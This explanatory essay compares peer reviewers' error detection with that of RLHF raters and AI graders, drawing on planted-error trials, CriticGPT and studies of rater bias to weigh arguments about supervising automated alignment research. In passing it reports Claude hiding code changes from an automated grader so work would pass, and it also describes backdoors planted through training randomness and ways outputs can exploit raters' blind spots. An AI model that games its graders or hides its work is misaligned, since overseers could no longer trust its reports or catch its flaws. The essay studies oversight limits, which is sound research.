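# Journal reviewers and AI training raters: how far the comparison holds

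## How reviewers and raters work, and why they are compared

In peer review, experts judge a manuscript before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially chatbots, to produce outputs that score highly on a learned prediction of what human judges prefer. Both rely on people to decide whether work they did not make is good, and those people sometimes approve work that is wrong, though the two have little else in common as institutions. Reviewers are experts in the manuscript's field, while raters are people an AI company pays, directly or through a contractor, to judge a model's outputs.

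Researchers have studied peer review for decades longer than they have studied AI rating. In some trials, experimenters planted errors in manuscripts and found that reviewers missed most of them. Other studies measured how often reviewers agree. People debating whether humans can supervise advanced AI have cited this research, some as a warning and some as reassurance. How well the findings apply to AI raters depends on what reviewers and raters do.

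### A manuscript goes through review

Suppose a team sends a medical journal its report of a drug trial. In its analysis, the team mistakenly omitted eleven patients who dropped out early, which makes the drug look better.

An editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it without sending it to reviewers. Otherwise, the editor invites two or three reviewers, who work separately. Each writes a report that lists problems and recommends accepting, revising or rejecting the manuscript. The reports often conflict, and the editor decides. If the manuscript isn't rejected, its authors usually revise it and answer the criticisms point by point, and the editor may send the new version to the same reviewers. Computer science conferences compress this process into a fixed timetable, with numerical scores and little room for revision.

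If no reviewer notices the missing patients, the journal publishes the result. This is a wrong approval, which means a judge has accepted something incorrect. Other scientists may still catch the mistake later by reanalysing the data or failing to get the same result.

Nobody knows how many mistakes an ordinary manuscript contains, so nobody can work out what share of them a reviewer finds. Experimenters therefore insert known mistakes, called planted errors, and measure the share that a judge reports, called the detection rate. A reviewer who reports three out of ten planted errors has a detection rate of 30%.

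### An output goes through RLHF

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to summarise the same trial. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the chatbot's training into three stages. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each request, and raters compare them.

A rater might see two summaries side by side, one that mentions that the analysis omitted eleven patients and another that leaves this out and reads more smoothly. The rater picks one. Developers ask for comparisons because people score inconsistently, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. However, the choice does not record how much better the preferred summary was.

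Next, developers train a reward model, usually a language model itself, to predict these choices. It assigns every response a number, and the gap between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to the other. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

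Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split among raters. When they differ by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring response, and when they differ by 2, it predicts 88%. The formula has no term for accuracy, so if 70% of raters prefer the smooth summary with the omission, the best-fitting reward model scores it about 0.85 higher than the honest one.

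In the third stage, the model under training, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model they started with. They do this because the score is only a prediction of approval, and approval is only a stand-in for quality. With enough training, the score can keep rising after true quality has stopped rising, which researchers call overoptimisation. Optimisation pressure is a more general term for how strongly outputs have been selected for scoring well with a judge.

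Raters see only a fraction of what the reward model scores. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, involved about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 episodes. Leike thought these numbers were small enough that people could have labelled every episode.

Developers of commercial models repeat this loop, collecting new comparisons of the newer model's outputs and updating the reward model. This partly resembles a journal's revision round. The new comparisons can expose responses that the reward model scored too highly, but responses that fool people will keep winning because the same sort of rater is judging them.

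Random errors in judgement vary from case to case and average out over many judgements, but systematic errors run in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as a way of recovering an underlying measure of desirability from noisy choices, which works well enough when the errors are random. If tired raters pick the better of two summaries only 60% of the time, a reward model fitted to thousands of such choices will still score the better one higher. But if 60% pick the worse one because it reads well, thousands more choices only make the wrong ranking more certain. A journal with three reviewers has little chance to average out errors, so one reviewer's carelessness can decide whether a manuscript is accepted. In RLHF, one rater's carelessness matters much less, and habits that raters share matter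 more.

### Where training feedback comes from in 2026

Human comparisons are still in use, but they are now one source of feedback among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

Experts also write scoring criteria, known as rubrics. Shan and Shao (2026) describe the usual calculation in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A grader scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. For the trial summary, one criterion might be that the response states how many patients left the study. The grader is commonly a model rather than a person, known as an AI grader. One experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used a Gemini model to grade responses to 402 prompts, each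 with about seven expert-written criteria. Grading cost about $12 for fifty training steps.

AI graders can also work from a constitution, a set of general principles that applies to every request. Either way, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, the policy may inherit the grader's biases. Where a computer can check whether an answer is right, developers don't need a grader's opinion. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) says such automatic checks are usually used for mathematics and code, and contrasts these with essay feedback, whose quality no single yes-or-no rule can capture.

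The peer review trials are relevant to only some kinds of AI training feedback. A reviewer reading a manuscript for mistakes is like a rater reading a response, especially when the rater is an expert with time to think. An expert who writes a rubric has to foresee the mistakes, because an AI grader working strictly from the rubric will not mark down an omission that no criterion mentions. When a program tests a piece of code, the rate at which a human reader detects mistakes hardly matters, though somebody still had to write the test.

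### Leike's argument from conference review

The larger purpose of Leike's essay, beyond reporting on InstructGPT, was to defend a plan for AI systems to do much of the work of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, while people check the results. The plan helps only if checking the work is easier than doing it, and Leike argued that, in general, "evaluation is easier than generation". Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to verify but slow to find. Similarly, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build.

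Leike uses academic research as an example, comparing the effort of writing a paper with that of reviewing it. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about three hours each, or 12 in total. Reviewing committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Leike took this as evidence of real signal amid the noise, and argued that if reviewers had agreed no better than chance, that would surely have counted against automating alignment research.

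The comparison of hours measures only effort. The 77% agreement needs a baseline, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers by lottery would agree on 62.5% of them. The more useful measure is agreement beyond chance, meaning how much more often two judges agree than they would by guessing at the same base rates. Even high agreement wouldn't show that the judges were accurate, since two committees could agree perfectly while both overlooking the eleven missing patients.

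Leike gives exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether encrypted data contains one. Leike also cautions that adversarial inputs, meaning work built to get past the evaluator, may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. One example is a hidden flaw, or backdoor, that a malicious system plants in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will find nothing wrong in the training code.

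In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike conceded that the worry does not depend on the AI being malicious. Training would reward an AI for alignment proposals that look good to people, including proposals with a fundamental flaw that people would struggle to find. Leike suggested measuring the danger by inserting flaws into AI answers and checking whether evaluators find them, which applies the planted-error trial to raters. But he acknowledged in passing that flaws people insert tend not to be very difficult to find.

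As a fallback, Leike argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would already be in trouble, because they couldn't convince colleagues of their good ideas. That is a fair point about human research, but it leaves open whether people can judge AI research as well as they judge each other's.

### Five reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, think they cannot. The authors work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and they set deliberate sabotage by AI aside. Their concern is with "fuzzy" tasks, those without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. On others, such as judging what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety, they argue that human judgement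 is systematically flawed. Human research contains undetected errors of this kind as well, but they give five reasons to expect the errors in AI research to be harder to identify:

1. Optimisation pressure. Developers optimise AI research for human approval to a greater extent than anything optimises human research. The errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
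2. Alien mistakes. AI agents may go wrong in ways that people do not, and reviewers may not think to look. An agent might give the file for a secret test of a model's honesty a name that reveals the test to the model.
3. More correlated research. Agents with the same weights, training process and data can share the same mistake, so ten papers in agreement may amount to much less than ten independent pieces of evidence.
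4. Research volume. A safety assessment built on AI research may rest on a far larger body of work, with more room for hidden dependencies between its parts. Reviewers may also have to hurry.
5. Arguments that people cannot evaluate. Methods for aligning a superhuman system may rest on concepts or reasoning that no human can follow.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for these points but report no measured detection rate to support them. They also say that many errors in current AI output are relatively easy to catch. Peer review has weaker versions of the same problems. Authors write to please reviewers, and whole fields share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether without supporting evidence.

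Science abandoned the aether because later experiments went against it, and the comparison with AI research looks weakest on this kind of correction. Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, made this point in a reply to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argued that human science can be trusted, even when individual judgement is poor, because different groups make different mistakes and correct one another. A field run on copies of one model loses much of that protection. An alignment error may also become apparent only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

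In a January 2026 post, Leike conceded that there had been little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's work on helping people to supervise them. Leike added that researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, and that they have found ways to measure progress in several branches of alignment research. So the two sides agree that human judgement on fuzzy questions is a poor training signal, but they differ on how much of the research depends on it. Leike thinks taste-based decisions take up a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research, while Pfau sees small judgement calls throughout the work, including which results to plot.

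### Which research people can judge

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) helps locate the disagreement by distinguishing three kinds of work. In some domains, evaluators can measure success with a single number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, and can use further experiments or mathematical proof to check their judgments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they think, argue and reach a view without an experiment or proof to check it. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating normal science fairly strong and the record on conceptual work pretty weak. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science and some of the rest is conceptual.

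On this scheme, the drug trial belongs to normal science. Such a field can be healthy despite a low detection rate, because reviewers are only one of its defences. Anyone who wants to apply the same rate to AI training has to ask what other defences the training has.

Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can try to follow the physics, or can look at the authors' reputations and at who reviewed the book. Most real evaluation mixes the two, including peer review, where a reviewer normally has reason to think the authors were trying to get things right. Carlsmith compares this to a manager whose checks catch an employee's accidental bugs but would miss bugs the employee was hiding. Evidence of good faith is harder to get for AI systems.

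RLHF can produce something like hidden bugs without anyone intending to deceive, because flaws lower an output's score only when they are visible. Anthropic (2026) reported more active concealment on its Transparency Hub. During some training exercises, Claude hid changes to code from the automated system that graded its work, so that the work would pass. Although the grader was a program rather than a person, the outputs had plainly come to depend on what it could detect.

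In a planted-error trial, the experimenter gives every reviewer the same fixed set of mistakes, and nobody studies which ones got through in order to write more like them. RLHF repeatedly changes a model's outputs in response to how they are judged, so a detection rate measured on a fixed set should overstate how many errors are caught during training. But training also pools thousands of judgements, which can cancel out much of the carelessness that lowers a single reviewer's score. How reliable can a model become if its training signal comes from experts who catch 30% of the errors in a fixed manuscript?

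## Experiments with errors planted in manuscripts

The 30% figure comes from trials at medical journals, and such an average can arise in two ways. Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of noticing each error, the chance that ten reviewers all miss the same one is about 3%. Alternatively, every reviewer might notice the same three errors and miss the other seven. The average is still 30%, but a thousand reviewers would find no more errors than one. Pooling judgements, as RLHF does, helps only in the first case. To apply the trials to AI training, we therefore need to know which errors reviewers missed. We also need to know what they recommended, since a reviewer can miss most of the errors in a bad paper and still reject it.

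### The trials and their averages

Fiona Godlee of the BMJ, a British general medical journal, published an early trial with two colleagues in 1998. They mainly tested whether reviews improve when reviewers can't see who wrote the paper or have to sign their reports. They took a paper the journal had accepted but not yet printed, inserted eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers without telling them about the experiment. Among the 221 who returned reports, the median reviewer found two of the eight errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signed reports improved the reviews.

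Martyn (2011), one of Godlee's colleagues, retold the result in *Peer review* as an imagined conversation between a journal editor and Socrates. When the editor complains about the reviewers, Socrates asks whether they have had any training. The editor admits that hardly any of them have. Socrates points out that the journal gave a difficult job to untrained people and then ran a study showing that they weren't very good at it.

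Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in a manuscript. Their reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors.

Socrates' complaint suggests training reviewers, and Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They took three published reports of randomised trials, all on ways of organising clinical work, such as medical records. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. BMJ reviewers who agreed to take part reviewed the first paper as a baseline. One group then attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-teaching package by post, and a third received no training. Everyone still in the study received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months after it. Unlike Godlee's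 reviewers, they knew that the papers were part of a study.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, covers 607 reviewers. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 (30%) in the second and 3.0 (33%) in the third.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only temporarily. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, the untrained group found 2.71, and Schroter and colleagues could no longer show a clear benefit from training. Most of the trained reviewers had expected to improve. They were not rushing, at least by the usual standards of the job, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* puts the average time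 per paper at just under two hours, with or without training.

Even the small rise across the three papers may be partly due to who stayed in the study. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, while those who continued had found 2.67. Those who continued found an average of 2.71 in the second paper, although many of them had received training in between.

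Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has since gathered ten studies of training for reviewers, covering 722 reviewers and 491 manuscripts. It concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors. This gives little reason to expect much from a short course, but a year of training in statistics might have a different effect. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews.

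### Which errors reviewers miss

In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial should assign patients to treatments by chance, and its comparison is unreliable if something else influences the assignment. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Schroter and colleagues concluded that editors shouldn't count on reviewers to detect most major errors, particularly those concerning a study's context.

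Detection rates for individual errors varied around this average. If a little over half of all reviewers caught the biased randomisation in the first paper, they caught the other eight errors only about a quarter of the time. This pattern seems to fall between the two extremes in the ten-error example. Even the most visible error was caught by some reviewers and missed by others, so some of the misses were random, and pooling reviews would help with those. But reviewers also caught some kinds of error more often than others, and pooling helps much less with an error that few of them notice.

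Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, give a finer breakdown without planting any errors. They collected 119 reports of randomised trials published in 24 journals, then retrieved the manuscripts as first submitted and the reviewers' reports on them. Experienced researchers, working in pairs, judged whether each manuscript gave adequate information on eight items from CONSORT, a standard checklist for reports of randomised trials. They also checked whether the authors had switched the primary outcome, the main result they had promised in advance to measure. Chauvin and colleagues could then compare the reviewers' reports with these judgements to count the problems that the reviewers had caught.

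They then gave the same manuscripts to 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report. Each completed an online training module and assessed one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that breaks every checklist item into specific pieces of information and has the user check whether each is present. The table shows the percentage of inadequate items that were criticized and the percentage of adequate items that were criticized (false alarms).

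| Item | Journal reviewers: caught | Journal reviewers: false alarms | COBPeer users: caught | COBPeer users: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the random sequence was generated | 34 | 23 | 76 | 15 |
| Results for each outcome | 33 | 35 | 94 | 44 |
| Definition of outcomes | 28 | 43 | 95 | 57 |
| Blinding (who knew which treatment a patient got) | 20 | 16 | 57 | 24 |
| Participant flow | 18 | 21 | 92 | 79 |
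| Trial registration | 11 | 12 | 89 | 5 |
| Switched primary outcome | 11 | 2 | 61 | 23 |
| Harms | 10 | 25 | 97 | 92 |
| Concealment of upcoming treatment assignments | 8 | 12 | 82 | 28 |
| All items | 19 | 20 | 84 | 37 |

The journal reviewers' detection rate ranges from 8% to 34% and is again highest for randomisation. These rates are for all of a manuscript's reviewers combined, 2.5 on average, because Chauvin and colleagues counted a gap as caught if any one reviewer mentioned it.

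The false alarms are more damaging. Journal reviewers criticised 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their criticism did not indicate whether anything was missing. Participant flow, for instance, covers what happened to the patients who entered a trial, including any who dropped out, so the eleven patients omitted from the drug trial would belong here. Reviewers raised the subject for 7 of the 39 manuscripts with a gap in this information and for 17 of the 80 without one. The exception was switched primary outcomes, which reviewers seldom noticed but almost never alleged wrongly.

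Nobody had asked the reviewers to check these items, and they had other things to judge, such as whether the research question was worth asking, so it would be unfair to conclude that they are useless. A gap in reporting is also different from an error in the research. Still, without the false-alarm column, the 19% would look like a low but genuine ability to detect gaps. The planted-error trials at the BMJ counted how many known errors reviewers caught but did not report how often they objected to things that were fine.

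A single novice using COBPeer caught 84% of the gaps. This suggests that the journal reviewers missed gaps largely because they weren't looking for them, since people with far less experience could find the same gaps once they had a list. The list, the training module and the absence of other duties probably all contributed, and Chauvin and colleagues' design can't separate their effects. A reminder alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Cochrane found that emails asking reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how complete the published reports are.

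But the reviewers using COBPeer also raised 241 false alarms among 650 adequate items, compared with 131 from the journal reviewers. Part of the increase comes from a stricter standard. Under COBPeer, an item is incomplete if any one piece of information is missing, whereas the experienced pairs looked for gaps serious enough to hinder someone using the trial. However, when the pairs rechecked all 372 false alarms from both groups, they changed their judgement on only eight.

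Checklists work best where the question has a definite answer. A trial report either gives a registration number or doesn't, and COBPeer users were right about this nearly every time. On the reporting of harms, they faulted 97% of the inadequate reports but also 92% of the adequate ones. The rubrics that developers use in AI training are also checklists. A reward based on a criterion like the harms item would score good and bad outputs nearly the same, so the policy would learn very little from it despite the 97% detection rate.

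### Finding errors and reaching the right verdict

Schroter and colleagues thought their three test papers were so poor that reviewers should recommend rejection, and most did. On the first paper, 70% of those who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. On the second, 76% of the untrained group, 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-taught group recommended it. So reviewers who reported under a third of the major errors still mostly made the right recommendation.

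One reason reviewers report only some of the planted errors is that they may see no point in going on once they have found enough to condemn a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care health sciences at Oxford, was one of the reviewers who unknowingly received a BMJ paper with eight planted errors. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, later cited the experiment as evidence that peer review doesn't work, and *Times Higher Education* then printed a letter from Greenhalgh. Greenhalgh recalled telling the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listing three fatal flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked for one. Greenhalgh's review scored at most three out of eight on a count of errors, although it gave the editors everything they needed to make the decision.

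Greenhalgh was sure many other reviewers would have done the same, and would "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to their day jobs. Schroter and colleagues also acknowledged that some of their reviewers may have stopped early.

Early stopping can't account for most of the misses, though. In Schroter's trial, the reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the others, even though only they had a reason to stop early. Most of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection failed to mention the biased randomisation, which should have been a reason to reject. Early stopping also doesn't explain why 16% of Godlee's reviewers reported no errors. Greenhalgh's objection is a good reason to treat 30% as a lower bound on what reviewers could have found, but only for the reviewers who recommended rejection.

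Judging reviewers by their verdicts would be too generous in these trials, because the test papers were unusually bad. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine major errors, and notices them independently, the chance of noticing at least one is 95%. Most real manuscripts with a serious mistake presumably have fewer than nine. The drug trial that left out eleven patients has one, so a reviewer with a 29% chance of noticing it has a 71% chance of missing it and, with no other objection, approving the paper. For work that is mostly sound, the detection rate is a better guide than the verdicts to how often reviewers will wrongly approve a paper.

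Every paper in Schroter's trial also deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have been right every time. This makes it hard to interpret the effect of training on recommendations. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group and 74% of the untrained group recommended rejection, even though the groups no longer differed clearly in the errors they found. Without a sound manuscript in the experiment, we can't tell whether the training taught reviewers to weigh errors better or made them harsher.

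Harshness matters less when a rater compares two AI outputs, because a rater who dislikes both still has to pick one. A single flaw may be enough to decide the choice. Suppose 30% of raters notice an error in one output and all of them pick the other. If the remaining 70% split evenly, 65% of raters choose the correct output. Under these assumptions, a 30% detection rate is enough for the reward model to learn the right ranking.

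The raters who miss the error won't split evenly if the flawed output appeals to them more for some other reason. If more than about 71% of them prefer it, the flawed output wins the overall vote. Whether that happens depends on what sways raters who haven't noticed the error, which a detection rate doesn't measure.

### The same errors with a more welcome result

In 2010, Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues tested whether a positive result influences reviewers. They fabricated a report of a randomised trial in two versions, one with a positive main finding and one that found no difference. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each judged one version. Both versions contained the same five planted errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle mistakes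 that only a trained reviewer reading carefully would find.

Reviewers were significantly more likely to recommend publishing the positive version. They also found fewer of its errors, an average of 0.41 (a detection rate of 8%) compared with 0.85 (17%) in the no-difference version, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Reviewers scored the methods section 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, although the two sections were identical.

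Reviewers may have found more errors in the version reporting that the treatment made no difference because they went back over the methods looking for a fault that would explain the result. That would be sensible. It's harder to excuse their giving an identical methods section a higher score when the finding was welcome. Whatever their reasons, they read the version with the welcome finding less critically.

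Emerson's result is the most troubling of these for RLHF, even though the gap is less than half an error per reviewer and comes from a single fabricated paper. Most of the other trials measured carelessness and lack of time or skill, and some of that will average out over enough judgements, but a shared preference for positive results won't. Emerson's reviewers caught about half as many of the same five errors when the paper reported a positive result. An author could therefore have made flaws less likely to be caught by changing only the conclusion.

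### Selection between submissions

Godlee's and Schroter's manuscripts began as honest reports by human researchers, and the experimenters who inserted the errors weren't trying to get them past reviewers. Some of the errors were too conspicuous. Schroter and colleagues say that BMJ reviewers wouldn't usually receive papers of such poor quality. A few of their reviewers traced the test papers to the published originals, and either assumed that the work must be good or realised that somebody had corrupted it and searched harder. People tend to plant errors that aren't very difficult to find, as Leike conceded about flaws inserted in AI answers. The same caution applies to bugs planted in code.

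The experimenters also set each manuscript's content in advance. Within those limits, planted-error trials are good evidence that experts with time to read an ordinary-looking paper by human authors will often miss major errors in it, even when they know they are taking part in a study.

Real authors can try more than one journal. In Martyn's dialogue, the editor tells Socrates that authors will usually send a rejected paper to another journal. With more than 3,000 biomedical journals to choose from, persistent authors will very probably find one that accepts it. Socrates observes that half a dozen or more reviewers may have read the paper by the time it appears in print, and asks whether all this reviewing isn't very costly. It may also fail to keep bad work out. If a flawed paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each journal and its authors never correct it, its chance of getting into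 at least one of five journals is 76%. The reviewers at the fifth journal are no worse than those at the first, but the paper has had more chances to meet reviewers who miss the flaw. A trial that sends out a manuscript only once measures the 25% chance at a single journal.

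## Experiments on raters checking AI outputs

A study at OpenAI closely resembles the BMJ trials. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then counted how many ChatGPT's own raters found. The team was testing critics, which are models trained to point out mistakes in other models' answers, and needed to know how well people did without one. Leike, whose talk proposed this kind of test, was a co-author.

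### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

The code came from OpenAI's training pipeline and was mostly Python. A contractor inserted a bug into one of ChatGPT's answers, then explained the bug as if they had caught it in somebody else's work. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the team asked contractors to check that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The team didn't enforce this strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to spot.

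Contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT then reviewed the altered code. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. The median review took about fifty minutes. Other contractors, who knew what the bug was but not who had written the review, judged whether the review had pointed out the bug.

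Going by McAleese and colleagues' bar chart, the raters caught roughly a quarter of the planted bugs. CriticGPT, a critic the team built from a GPT-4 model, caught roughly 85%. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted to write a critique, also caught far more than the raters did.

McAleese and colleagues read some of the human reviews to find out why people did so badly. They thought the main reason was that raters working alone wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. They thought the next reason was gaps in knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, followed by the difficulty of some of the bugs.

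The team found that a critique with more claims was more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and imaginary bugs. Human reviews had far fewer of both, but they missed bugs because they were short. So part of the critics' lead came from a readiness to complain, as with the COBPeer users, but probably not all of it. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors who were told to mark down trivial complaints still preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

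The contractors had tested the bugs on a model, so if anything the selection put the AI critics at a disadvantage, not the human raters. CriticGPT did benefit from training on similar bugs, and it learned not to report types of error that were rare among them. But ordinary ChatGPT had no such training and still easily beat the raters.

Two years earlier, another OpenAI team had obtained a similar figure with prose. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) paid people to write summaries containing a flaw that would be hard to detect. Raters then tried to list everything wrong with each summary. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. They found the intended flaw in 27% of cases.

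The detection rates of a quarter, 27%, and 29% (for major errors, among Schroter's reviewers) are probably similar because of how people choose errors to plant, rather than because of a constant of human attention. Someone designing such a trial wants errors that are neither obvious nor nearly impossible to find, and a different choice would produce a different rate. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) sorts the errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers by severity, and almost every AI reviewer detected more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the errors were to find.

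### Answers rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors that nobody had planted. They ran a version of CriticGPT over a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which was unrelated to code. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had marked flawless.

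The 24% and the 6% cover different sets of answers, so the gap between them doesn't measure the size of a blind spot that raters share. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had flagged a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers whether or not a critic would have flagged them. If the critic flagged half of all the answers, the confirmed problems come to 12% of the total. If it flagged a quarter, they come to 6%, and the gap disappears. McAleese and colleagues don't report the share. Some of the 24% may also be mistaken, since critics report problems that don't exist and a confident critique can persuade a rater that they do.

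Even a real gap could arise without a shared blind spot. Suppose 24% of the "flawless" answers had a serious problem, and each rater independently had a one in four chance of noticing it, as with the planted bugs. A second rater would then mark down 6% of the answers, which is what happened. In that case, adding raters would expose most of the problems, whereas it would expose none if nobody in the pool could recognise them. The audit is consistent with either explanation, or a mixture of the two. The reasons McAleese and colleagues gave for the missed bugs suggest a mixture, because a second rater may catch what a hasty rater missed, but can't make up for ignorance of a library that hardly anyone in the pool has used.

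Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) provide better evidence on the effect of pooling ratings in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited raters through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and had them check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, using the web. Individual raters agreed with a carefully made reference label 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, over an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, agreed 80.6% of the time.

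If each rater had an independent 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. Pooling the raters' judgments produced little more than a third of that gain. Where the majority disagreed with the reference label, either most of the raters were wrong or the label was. These were general-purpose raters rather than trained fact-checkers, and a more expert pool might share fewer mistakes. Still, the result is direct evidence that a large part of raters' error is systematic.

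### Confident wording

An answer's tone can lead different raters to make the same mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

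| Style of answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | The researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers marked the most. The crowdworkers marked 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, 21% as many in ordinary answers and 9% as many in assertive ones. These ratios only approximate detection rates, because nobody checked whether the two groups had marked the same errors. The researchers also admitted that they weren't strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment, but a bias would have to be very large to reverse the order of the three answer types.

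Emerson's reviewers found half as many errors in a paper when its conclusion was welcome. Here a change of tone reduced error detection at least as much, and a model can change its tone more easily than an author can change a trial's result. Length accounts for part of the difference in true error rates. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be false.

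The manuscript trials didn't show what sways a judge who hasn't noticed the error. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers score the same answers for overall quality, and more assertive answers scored higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. So a rater who misses a false statement may well prefer the answer that contains it. The correlation doesn't show how much the assertive tone itself raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more confident.

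Overall impressions affected the marking of errors too. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate, although relevance has no bearing on truth. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes a similar pattern in people evaluating model answers, whose judgements depended more on fluency and naturalness than on factual accuracy.

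### Experts and current models

How well crowdworkers checked the models of 2023 may be a poor guide to how well experts check those of 2026. Medicine offers a good test, because many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to sign. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. Although the notes covered their own profession's daily work, the physicians did about as well as OpenAI's contractors.

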